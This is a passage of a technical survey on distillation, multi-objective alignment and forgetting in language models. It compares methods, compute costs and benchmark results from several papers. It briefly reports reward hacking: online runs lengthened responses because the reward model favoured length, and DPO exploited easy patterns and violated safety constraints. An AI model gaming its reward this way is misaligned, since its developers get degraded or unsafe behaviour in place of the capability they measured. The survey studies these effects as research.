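Here M is the number of teachers, N_m the number of prompts for teacher m, T_mi the number of tokens in the response to the i-th of those prompts, and d_mit the KL divergence at token t. Extra weight did not help the domains that received it. Business tasks that use tools had the largest share of tokens under plain averaging, but the student ended up worse at them than the original checkpoint. In plain MOPD, this drop lowered the overall recovery by about 17 percentage points.

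Distilling on random prompts gave a lower distillation loss than distilling on selected prompts, but produced a less capable student. The student and specialist probably already agreed on most of the random prompts, so the student had little to learn from them. Distillation loss is therefore a poor measure of whether the student is acquiring the specialist's abilities.

Starting the student from a merged model helps because the student needs to assign enough probability to the tokens that the specialist ranks highly. Liang and colleagues measured what share of the student's 32 most likely tokens were also among the specialist's top 32. In general reasoning, merging raised this overlap from 69% to 75% before distillation began.

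General reasoning still lagged after the first stage, and more distillation barely changed it. The second stage averaged the student's parameters with the reasoning specialist's, which raised the student's overlap with that specialist from 77% to 86% but reduced its overlap with the domain-reasoning specialist. The student was then distilled from both specialists for ten updates, with a frozen copy of the first-stage student used to preserve the other skills. General reasoning rose to 99.6% of its specialist's score, while business understanding and domain reasoning each fell by just under a point. Distilling from all six specialists again instead brought general reasoning to only 88.0% of its specialist's score.

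A second experiment used public data and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, with specialists in medicine, law, finance, tool use and instruction following. The full recipe recovered 97.5% of the specialists' gain, IM-MOPD 94.1%, plain MOPD 71.0% and weight averaging 26.1%. Three of the five specialists began with less than 70% overlap, lower than most in the first experiment, yet plain MOPD did far better than it had there, so low overlap can't be the whole explanation. The specialists' average gain was also much larger, at 27 points, so a small loss in one domain mattered less.

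### When the specialists stay close

*Branch and Consolidate* studies specialists that have moved further from their common checkpoint than reinforcement learning alone usually takes them. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) fine-tunes the student on a fixed set of successful responses sampled from each specialist. Liang and colleagues cite it as evidence that well-tuned SFT can recover most of the gain from specialists that remain close to their common checkpoint.

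A specialist that is close to the student writes responses the student might have written, so the filtered data covers situations the student will encounter. Small differences add up over a long response. If the student would choose the specialist's token 99.9% of the time, it has a 37% chance of matching the specialist for 1,000 tokens. At 99%, the chance is 0.004%. Most of the text the student writes is then unlike its training data, and on-policy distillation has a clear advantage because it trains on the student's own text.

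Merging also works better when the specialists are close to one another. In *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined three specialists trained from the same three-billion-parameter checkpoint by reinforcement learning in mathematics, code and instruction following. The checkpoint averaged 24.9 on six benchmarks. Merging with Task Arithmetic raised the average to 31.5, and plain distillation raised it to 31.4. Merging and then distilling, with more weight on domains where the student still trailed its teacher, gave 32.2. During much of this training, the student's estimated ability already matched the teacher's although their token probabilities still differed, and in that case further imitation changes how the student writes without making it more capable.

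### Distillation or reinforcement learning on mixed tasks

One alternative to training specialists is mixed-task reinforcement learning, which pools the prompts from all domains and scores each response with the reward for its own domain. Another is cascade reinforcement learning, which trains one model on the domains in sequence. *MOPD* (2026) compared both methods with distillation, SFT on specialist responses and parameter merging, using the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Distillation scored 5.5 points higher than the next-best method on a normalised scale, and closed 91% to 95% of the gap between student and teacher in every domain.

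Training in that study was stable only when the teachers started from the same model as the student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Δ-MOPD, a variant for teachers that started from other models. It takes the change in a teacher's logits during the teacher's own training, adds it to the student's initial logits, and uses the sum as the student's target. The student then learns what the teacher gained from training without copying the teacher's earlier behavior.

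Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* that mixed-task reinforcement learning outperformed distillation from specialists when the teachers were smaller than the student. They trained an eight-billion-parameter student on four kinds of logic and number puzzles, with a four-billion-parameter specialist for each. The trained students' scores are averages over five points in training, so they also reflect how fast each method learned.

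| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 5.0 |
| Four specialists | 44.7 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 43.1 |
| Mixed-task reinforcement learning | 47.7 |
| On-policy reverse distillation | 58.8 |

Distillation quickly brought the student close to the specialists' level, where it stopped improving. Reinforcement learning was slower but improved the student beyond the specialists' level. Copying a teacher works well when the teacher is about as good as the student can become, but it limits a student that could become better.

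On-policy reverse distillation, the paper's method, keeps the reward as the objective and uses the teacher only to speed up learning. At each token, it finds the direction in which training moved the teacher's logits and enlarges the part of the student's gradient along that direction by up to half. For example, if the teacher moved along the first axis, a student gradient of (3, 1) becomes (4.5, 1) at full strength. A gradient of (−3, 1) becomes (−4.5, 1), so the student can also move away from the teacher faster when the reward supports it. The student surpassed all four specialists in their own domains. When every response in a group earns the same reward, there is no gradient to enlarge. This happened in most groups with a 1.7-billion-parameter student whose answers were mostly invalid.

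## What each method costs to run

All of these methods use computing time to generate responses, score them and train on them, but they differ in how often they do each.

| Cost | Data-centric pipeline | On-policy reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | Once, or once per round | At every step | At every step |
| Scoring responses | Once, or once per round | At every step | At every step, by the teacher |
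| Training | A few passes over a fixed dataset | One or more updates per batch | One update per batch |
| Repeating the run with new settings | Training only | Everything again | Everything again |

To try five learning rates with RCS, a developer generates the responses once and reuses them in all five training runs. With GDPO, the developer has to generate new responses for each run.

As a rule of thumb, generating or scoring a token takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter, and training on it takes about six. Generation can still be the slowest step because a model generates one token at a time, while scoring and training process all the tokens of a response together.

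Memory is a separate constraint. Ordinary full training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, while a frozen model needs about two. For a seven-billion-parameter policy, SFT needs 112 GB, and DPO needs 126 GB because it adds a frozen reference model. GRPO with a KL penalty and two reward models of the same size needs 154 GB, and PPO needs 266 GB because it also trains a value model. Each further objective adds 14 GB for its reward model. Training only a small adapter reduces all these figures considerably.

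### Counting the responses

Published settings give the following totals for one run of each method. The RCS row assumes a dataset of 10,000 prompts.

| Method | Calculation | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 10,000 prompts × 3 models | 30,000 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20,000 prompts × 2 rounds | 40,000 |
| RCS | 10,000 prompts × 8 responses | 80,000 |
| GDPO, tool calling | 100 steps × 512 prompts × 4 rollouts | 204,800 |
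| GDPO, coding | 400 steps × 512 prompts × 16 rollouts | 3.3 million |
| GDPO, mathematics | 500 steps × 512 prompts × 16 rollouts | 4.1 million |

In the GDPO rows, the batch size of 512 is taken to mean prompts, which is what batch size usually means in verl, the software NVIDIA used for training. If it means responses instead, the three totals would be 51,200, 204,800 and 256,000. The mathematics run used dynamic sampling, which replaces groups of rollouts that carry no training signal, so its total may be higher than 4.1 million.

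These runs reuse the same prompts many times. The model writes about 51 responses to each of the 4,000 tool-calling questions and about 102 to each of the 40,000 mathematics problems, compared with eight per prompt in RCS.

Response length can matter more than the number of responses. *GDPO* caps responses at 1,024 tokens for tool calling and 8,000 for mathematics, so the tool-calling run can produce at most 210 million tokens and the mathematics run 33 billion. The mathematics run has 20 times as many responses but up to 156 times as many tokens. Training for brevity reduces the total. After about 100 steps, nearly all responses were within its 4,000-token limit, which lowers the maximum to about 20 billion tokens. A single long response can still delay a batch while the other processors wait. With the 1.5B model, the longest response in each batch grew sharply under GRPO after about 400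 steps but kept getting shorter under GDPO.

The compute needed for scoring depends on the objective. RCS scores ten responses per prompt, including the two from the dataset, so 10,000 prompts and two objectives require 200,000 scores. GDPO's mathematics run needs 8.2 million scores, but a program checks the answers and lengths with almost no compute. If two reward models as large as the policy produced these scores instead, scoring would take twice as much arithmetic as generation.

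### SIPO's reviews and rewrites

SIPO generates a draft, a review and a rewrite for each weighting. Its formulas use the same weightings for sampling as for the four blended models in the filter, which implies four weightings and twelve texts per prompt, or 30,000 texts for the 2,500 BeaverTails prompts. Each draft or rewrite requires running both specialist models together, while each review requires only one, so the work is equivalent to generating 50,000 texts with a single model. The model also has to process two worked examples in the prompt for every review.

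The filter then uses six models to score four drafts, four rewrites and the two original answers, which makes 60 scores per prompt and 150,000 in total. SIPO obtained 2,102 usable answers, or one for every 14 texts. It also needs four DPO runs, two before sampling and two after. Li and colleagues call reducing the computation SIPO needs an open problem.

### GPU hours for the same model on the same hardware

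Two papers report the compute used to train Llama-2-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF. Both used small adapters, 8-bit weights and V100 processors with 32 GB of memory. The table gives the compute in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one processor running for an hour.

| Method | Weightings covered | *ParetoHqD* | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the weighted reward | 5 | 2,273 | 1,477 |
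| Rewarded soups | Any, from two PPO models | 924 | 623 |
| MOD | Any, from two PPO models | 924 | |
| MODPO | 5 | 514 | |
| Rewards-in-Context | Any, from one model | 132 | 153 |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 56 | |

MODPO takes less than a quarter of the time that PPO does for the same five weightings of the objectives. ParetoHqD takes 42% of the time that Rewards-in-Context (RiC) does. The two papers report different times for the methods they both measured. In one paper, PPO took 54% longer than in the other, and RiC took 14% less time. RiC therefore took 6% as long as PPO in the first paper and 10% as long in the second, even though both used the same model, type of processor and number of weightings.

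ParetoHqD needs little compute partly because it trains on far fewer examples than RiC. According to the published breakdowns, RiC's first stage processes 160,000 training examples in 54 GPU hours, or 1.2 seconds per example. ParetoHqD's first stage processes 1,600 per weighting in 0.56 hours, or 1.3 seconds per example.

Producing 30,000 new responses for ParetoHqD's second stage takes about 47 GPU hours, or 5.6 seconds per response. This is 83.5% of the method's total GPU time. Each of RiC's later rounds takes 49.6 GPU hours. Fine-tuning should take about 11 of those hours at the rate of RiC's first stage, which leaves about seven seconds to generate and score each response. On this hardware, producing a new response therefore takes roughly five times as long as training on an existing one, although generation requires less arithmetic. Faster generation software would reduce this gap.

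### Covering many weightings

Which method needs the least compute depends on how many trade-offs the developer wants to offer. Training compute grows in proportion to the number of weightings for PPO and MODPO, but stays fixed for rewarded soups, MOD and RiC. ParetoHqD uses the largest share of its compute to generate new data, and that amount is also fixed. Each extra weighting adds only 0.56 GPU hours for the first stage and, judging by the total for fine-tuning, about 0.28 for the second.

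Scaling the hours measured in *ParetoHqD* gives these estimates for two objectives:

| Method | 1 weighting | 11 weightings | 50 weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the weighted reward | 455 | 5,000 | 22,700 |
| MODPO | 103 | 1,130 | 5,140 |
| Rewarded soups or MOD | 924 | 924 | 924 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| ParetoHqD | about 50 | 56 | 88 |

For a single balanced model, MODPO takes less compute than RiC, and one PPO run takes half as much as rewarded soups. For 11 weightings of the objectives, RiC takes less compute than MODPO, and rewarded soups takes less than a separate PPO run for each weighting. ParetoHqD would start to take more compute than RiC at a little over 100 weightings.

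The number of weightings to cover grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. At 455 GPU hours per weighting, PPO would need about 30,000 GPU hours to cover three objectives. Rewarded soups would need only one more PPO run for three objectives than for two.

Training hours also exclude the compute needed to use the model. Rewarded soups and MOD take the same compute to train, but MOD needs roughly twice as much for every answer because it runs both models. For a service with many users, this extra compute could soon exceed any saved in training.

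### MRACL: choosing prompts to shorten the run

A developer can also make reinforcement learning cheaper by choosing more useful prompts. Liu, Huo and colleagues, in *MRACL*, do this with a curriculum that depends on all the objectives. Before training, the model writes four responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them from 0 to 10 on every objective. MRACL stores each prompt's average scores as a vector R and updates it whenever the prompt comes up in training. At step t of T, it gives each prompt the value

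$$\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)\,\|R-\bar R\| \;+\; \frac{t}{T}\cdot\frac{\|R-R_{\min}\|}{\cos^2\theta+0.5} \;-\; 0.2\,E$$

and favours prompts with low values. The first term is the distance from the average over all prompts, R̄, so early training concentrates on prompts of typical difficulty. The second term favours prompts with low scores that are balanced across objectives. Here R_min contains the lowest possible scores, and θ is the angle between the prompt's scores and the direction in which all objectives improve together. E is positive if the prompt's scores have recently risen.

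Suppose the average scores are 6 on both of two objectives. Leaving out E, three prompts would get these values:

| Prompt's scores | Start of training | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 and 3 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 2 and 9 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.6 |

MRACL starts with the typical prompt and later prefers the one with low scores on both objectives. The prompt with unequal scores always ranks last, although the objectives may conflict most on that prompt. A bonus for rarely used prompts ensures that it still appears sometimes.

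Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 UltraFeedback prompts for truthfulness, helpfulness, uncertainty and instruction following. The MRACL curriculum converged 2.55 times as fast as training without a curriculum and 1.62 times as fast as DUMP, a curriculum based on predicted advantages. A separate judge, DeepSeek-R1, compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's. After 50 steps, MRACL had an average win rate of 59.1%, above the 57.4% that training without a curriculum reached after 100. At step 100, MRACL reached 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DUMP and 60.9% for SpeedRL, the best of the other curricula. MRACL's advantage was smaller on a safety dataset with only two objectives.

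MRACL scores the prompts before training, which takes two hours on eight A800 processors, although Liu and colleagues say the method adds no further computation. A full training run of 120 steps takes about ten hours. If ordinary training needs all 120 steps, MRACL needs 47, or about four hours. The initial scoring brings the total to six hours, so MRACL is about 1.7 times as fast as ordinary training. Including the scoring time also reduces its speed-up over DUMP from 1.62 to about 1.1. The scoring adds less time per run if the developer reuses the scores for several runs from the same starting model.

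These timings also give a rough idea of how much of a reinforcement learning run is spent generating and scoring responses. The initial scoring covers 60,000 responses in 2 hours, while the run itself uses about 61,000, with two rollouts per prompt, and takes 10 hours. If generation and scoring were as fast during training as in the initial scoring, they would take about a fifth of the run. Their real share is probably larger, because small batches use the processors less efficiently and some processors sit idle until the longest responses finish. Using four rollouts instead of two doubled the number of responses but lengthened the run only from 10 hours to 16, so part of the running time doesn't depend on the number of responses.

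Using fewer rollouts also saves time. DUMP's final reward fell from 33.8 with four rollouts to 33.0 with two and 32.1 with one, while MRACL improved steadily in all three settings.

### Distillation from six specialists

Liang and colleagues used 32 H100 processors to merge six specialists into a student model with 35 billion parameters, of which about three billion are active for each token. The first stage took 550 GPU hours and the second took 35, and together they ran for about 18 hours of real time. The full schedule for the first stage has 164 updates with 256 new prompts each, and the student writes one response per prompt, so it needs at least 42,000 responses. Repeating the prompts that the student got wrong could raise this to about 68,000, still less than 2% of the number in GDPO's mathematics run. The responses are long, though, averaging about 3,000 tokens across the six domains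 before distillation.

Adding the second stage raised the share of the specialists' gain that the student recovered by 5.7 percentage points. Doubling the length of the first stage instead raised it by only 2.7 points and added roughly 15 times as much cost.

The 585 hours exclude the training of the six specialists and the part of the run after the best checkpoint, which produced other checkpoints for comparison. A developer who already has the specialists can use this figure for the hours needed to merge them, but it is not comparable with the hours needed to train a model for several objectives from the start.

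### Costs that the published figures leave out

GPU hours from different papers can't be used to rank the methods, because the hardware and the training differed. An H100 can do about eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic per hour as a V100. The V100 tests trained small adapters on a seven-billion-parameter model, while Liang and colleagues trained all the parameters of a much larger one.

Reported figures often leave out reward models. The V100 tests used small public reward models, so the figures don't include the compute used to train them or the work of collecting the human labels. MRACL's reward model has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active for each token. By the rule of thumb above, scoring a token with it takes about as much arithmetic as training the seven-billion-parameter policy on that token. Liu and colleagues don't list this compute separately.

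Repeated runs can use more compute than the final one. Lu and colleagues found that identical REINFORCE runs converged at very different speeds, so they ran every method three times and reported the fastest run. A developer who follows this procedure needs compute for all three. Liang and colleagues tested 27 variants of their first stage, which would take nearly 15,000 GPU hours at about 550 each. A developer who adopts the finished recipe avoids most of this testing, but may have to repeat some of it if the specialists are very different.

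Choosing weights also takes compute. NVIDIA's comparison of four length weights, with and without the conditional reward, took eight runs and about 33 million responses for GDPO alone. With RCS, a developer can choose new pairs for each weighting from the same 80,000 scored responses and repeat only the training.

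## Experiments that compare the two approaches under equal conditions

Most papers on multi-objective alignment compare a new method with others from its own family. Exceptions include MODPO, which roughly matched reinforcement learning on a weighted reward, and ParetoHqD, which beat it. But the methods in those comparisons differed in much more than when the model wrote its responses. To isolate the effect of that timing, an experiment has to keep the model, prompts and rewards the same and change only how recent the responses are.

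### Refreshing the data every s updates

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran such an experiment at Meta. One copy of the model generates responses while another trains on them, and the generating copy receives the trained copy's parameters after every s updates. With s = 1, each batch comes from the current model, as in on-policy reinforcement learning. With s = ∞, the generating copy never changes, so all the responses come from the starting model, as in a data-centric pipeline. Intermediate values of s give semi-online training.

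The two families are therefore the ends of one scale. In a run of 1,500 updates, the data come from 1,500 versions of the model at s = 1, 150 at s = 10, and one at s = ∞. SIPO and Rewards-in-Context are close to the offline end because they sample new responses only after a full round of training.

All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics problems, a program checked the answers, and DPO trained on pairs of one correct and one wrong response. For open-ended requests from real ChatGPT conversations, a reward model scored the responses, and DPO paired the best with the worst. GRPO used the same scores directly. Meta trained separate models for the two tasks. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, the win rate on AlpacaEval corrected for length, and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

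| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | | |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved only about half of online DPO's gain on each benchmark. In mathematics, refreshing the data every 100 updates (s = 100) was enough to match online DPO. On open-ended requests, s = 100 was too unstable to use. With s = 10, DPO nearly matched the online version on AlpacaEval but achieved only two thirds of its gain on Arena-Hard. These runs had only 1,000 prompts, which the model went through in 32 updates, so s = 100 meant about three passes between refreshes.

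Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally, so how recently the training data was generated mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Semi-online training also has a practical advantage, because the model generating the responses can produce those for the next s updates in parallel.

Training on fresh data did not prevent reward hacking. In the online and semi-online runs on open-ended requests, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues compensated by using a length-normalised reward to choose checkpoints.

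### Training on both kinds of reward

The same study then combined the two tasks, using online DPO throughout. The AlpacaEval figures in this table aren't comparable with those in the table above, because GPT-4o judged both open-ended benchmarks here, while an older GPT-4 model judged AlpacaEval in the earlier table.

| Training data | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
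| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Open-ended only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Open-ended, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then open-ended | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Joint training nearly matched the mathematics specialist and slightly beat the open-ended specialist. The results of sequential training depended heavily on the order. Training on open-ended requests last left mathematics performance below its starting level, while training on mathematics last added to the open-ended gains.

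Some of the improvement on open-ended requests may come from extra data. The open-ended specialist trained on 1,000 prompts, while the joint run used 50,000 open-ended prompts and the run that finished with open-ended prompts used 100,000. Extra open-ended data can't explain the rise from 62.8 to 71.9, because the second stage of the run with that rise contained only mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the score rose because the open-ended benchmarks include mathematics and code questions.

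The experiment provides limited evidence about conflicting objectives because each prompt had only one kind of reward, so no response could score well on one objective and badly on another. It also didn't include an offline version of the joint run, so it doesn't show whether training on stored data would have balanced the two tasks any worse.

### Fresh responses or a better judge

In Meta's experiment, the same program or reward model labelled the pairs in every run. In ordinary comparisons of offline and iterative DPO, both the responses and the source of the labels differ. Offline DPO uses the existing responses and labels in a dataset, while iterative DPO trains a reward model on those labels and uses it to judge new responses.

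In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared offline and iterative DPO starting from the same preference labels. They relabelled HH-RLHF with a reward model that served as the ground truth, then trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Three rounds of iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes. A reward model trained on those labels was also more accurate on new responses than the rewards implied by the DPO policy.

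DP3O keeps the stored responses but adds the reward model's estimate of how likely each response is to be preferred. If the reward model gives answer A a 70% chance of beating answer B, DPO learns a moderate preference for A instead of treating it as the certain winner. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took 42% less training time, without generating any new responses. Some of the benefit usually credited to fresh data therefore comes from the reward model that judges the responses. This doesn't explain Meta's result, where the judge was the same throughout.

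Online training also depends on accurate scoring of responses. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a clear advantage for online methods when a strong reward model or a program can score the responses. When developers have only a preference dataset, the result depends heavily on the reward model they can train on it.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, offer a reason why fresh pairs help. If the preferred responses follow a distribution π⁺ and the rejected ones an independent distribution π⁻, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

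$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y|x)}{\pi^-(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π⁺, the distribution of preferred responses, so the trained model can be only as good as those responses. The experiments matched the formula: better preferred responses consistently improved the model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

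In online DPO, the preferred responses improve as the model does. A pipeline that improves responses in another way, as SIPO does by rewriting them, might therefore gain some of the same benefit without refreshing them often, but none of these studies tested that.

### Abilities that the training does not reward

Training for one objective can also damage abilities that no reward covers, and several studies find that on-policy training causes less of this damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. Both methods used the same prompts, and GRPO had no KL penalty and rewarded only correct answers. They tried dozens of settings for each method and plotted accuracy on the new task against performance on six benchmarks of existing abilities. Those abilities hardly changed under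 GRPO. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only when they declined, and the decline was sharpest when the new task was mathematics.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters. The tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic game called Countdown. The SFT data contained only correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on the others, which included mathematics and two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

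| Model and trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

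SFT also reduced general helpfulness. The Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.6% before training. It fell to 23.5%, 11.6% and 0% after SFT on the three tasks, but stayed between 41% and 43% after GRPO.

Both papers attribute the difference to on-policy data. REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot a similarly small amount, so GRPO's advantage calculation can't be what protects the model from forgetting. Removing the KL penalty also made little difference, except when Llama was trained on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues found that an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like SFT.

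The test in *Retaining by Doing* most relevant to data-centric pipelines is rejection sampling followed by SFT, where the starting model generates the responses. This method caused far more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. With the one-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, the loss was 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. When the model instead generated new responses at the start of each epoch, SFT reached its usual accuracy with little or no forgetting. As in Meta's experiment, refreshing the responses occasionally gave most of the benefit.

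### The KL explanation

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that the further training moves a model from its original behaviour on the new task, the more it forgets. Suppose a model solves a problem by method X 30% of the time and by method Y 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Keeping only its correct responses gives a mixture of 75% X and 25% Y, whose KL divergence from the model is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If an expert's demonstrations all use Y, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Matching either dataset would give the model perfect accuracy, but matching the demonstrations requires a much larger change.

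Filtering a model's own responses for correctness provably gives the smallest KL divergence from the original model that perfect accuracy allows. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning also provably converges to the closest policy that always succeeds. In a small image-classification task, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the parameter changes explained 34% to 58%. For language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The image task was simple enough to calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary for good retention.

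Other results fit this explanation less well. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14 points after rejection sampling and SFT on MMLU, where the KL was 3.0, but only 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown, where it was 34.9. KL may not be comparable between such different tasks. But in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more old abilities than SFT despite a larger KL. *GFT* (2026) found the expected pattern in a small mathematics model, where SFT had both the largest KL and the most forgetting.

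The results for rejection sampling are also in tension with the proof. According to the proof, a model's own correct responses are the closest possible training data. But the small Llama model's KL on MMLU was 39.3 after SFT on such data, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. The data can't explain that distance, so SFT must have moved the model well past the distribution it was supposed to learn.

### Lower learning rates

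The size of the updates is one likely cause of the forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated the worst case in *Retaining by Doing*, where SFT on MMLU had lowered Llama's performance on other tasks by 38.5 points. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain on MMLU and lost essentially nothing on the other tasks. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but found that the model learned less as well as forgetting less. Smaller batches may make the difference, because they allow more updates in each pass over the data.

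Joshi and colleagues then compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a form of on-policy distillation whose teacher is a copy of the student that has seen the correct demonstration. For each method, they chose the settings with the best sum of gain on the new task and change in nine older abilities, two of them related to safety. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points, were:

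| New task | SFT: gain / loss | SDFT: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

SFT roughly matched SDFT on the first two tasks but not on the bar exam. When the loss of older abilities was limited to three points, SFT gained only 7.3 points on the bar exam, while SDFT gained 18.5. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training therefore seems to have an advantage when a task requires large changes to the model, but a much smaller one than the earlier papers suggested.

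Comparisons that tune each method only for the new task exaggerate the difference between the methods. On chemistry, choosing SFT's settings this way raised its gain by 2.2 points and its loss by 7.1 points. A poorly chosen learning rate can also hurt SFT in the opposite way. *Branch and Consolidate* may have done this by using a learning rate suited to distillation for every method.

The source of the demonstrations matters too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on responses from a larger Qwen model forgot less than a Gemma model trained on the same responses. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the Qwen model even scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified classifier that correct demonstrations can cause forgetting merely because the model also learns their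 style.

SFT can also preserve old abilities if some of the training data is old. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents old and new behaviour as two bell curves. If SFT uses only new data, the share of old behaviour eventually falls to zero, but if a fifth of the data is old, old behaviour keeps a one-fifth share. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the latest model answer some old prompts again and add the high-scoring answers to the next SFT dataset. They attribute the benefit mainly to the model having written the answers itself. But replaying its low-scoring answers, which it also wrote itself, did worse than replaying the original data, so quality matters too.

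### Safety and helpfulness

Nearly all the evidence on forgetting comes from training on tasks with checkable answers. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that rewarding models for correct answers on such tasks improved their reasoning, while safety stayed the same or improved on five adversarial benchmarks. This is encouraging for developers who want to add skills to a model that is already safe.

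Training on fresh responses from the current model may not protect its other abilities when it is trained for helpfulness with a learned reward model. In Meta's experiment, fully online DPO on open-ended requests lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, even though the responses were fresh. If the reward model gives high scores to a flawed kind of answer, on-policy training will teach that answer too. For example, a helpfulness reward model that scores burglary instructions highly would probably make the trained model more harmful, even with fresh responses.

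*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) comes closest to testing the two families on both objectives. It trained models to answer search queries and scored them on several dimensions of safety and usefulness. DPO tended to exploit easy patterns such as response length and often violated complex safety constraints. The best model, which expert reviewers also preferred, used GRPO with a gated reward that counts usefulness only when the answer is safe. Without the gate, GRPO was unstable on safety, so the results depended on the reward rule as well as the training method. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference was due to fresh responses.

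### Selecting the best of n responses

The simplest form of rejection sampling to analyse is best-of-n, which keeps only the highest-scoring of n responses. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compare it with the most reward that any method can gain for a given KL divergence. For the best policy π* under a KL penalty of strength β, the average gain over the reference model is exactly

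$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

They also rewrite this gain as a covariance, which a developer can estimate before training by scoring samples from the reference model. With several objectives, the same formula applies to the weighted sum of their scores.

If the rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, the limit is √(2·KL), and best-of-n comes close to it:

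| n | KL from the starting model | Average gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Best-of-n also nearly reached the limit in experiments on safety and summarisation, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. Best-of-n is therefore a nearly optimal way to use a reward model when the change to the language model is small.

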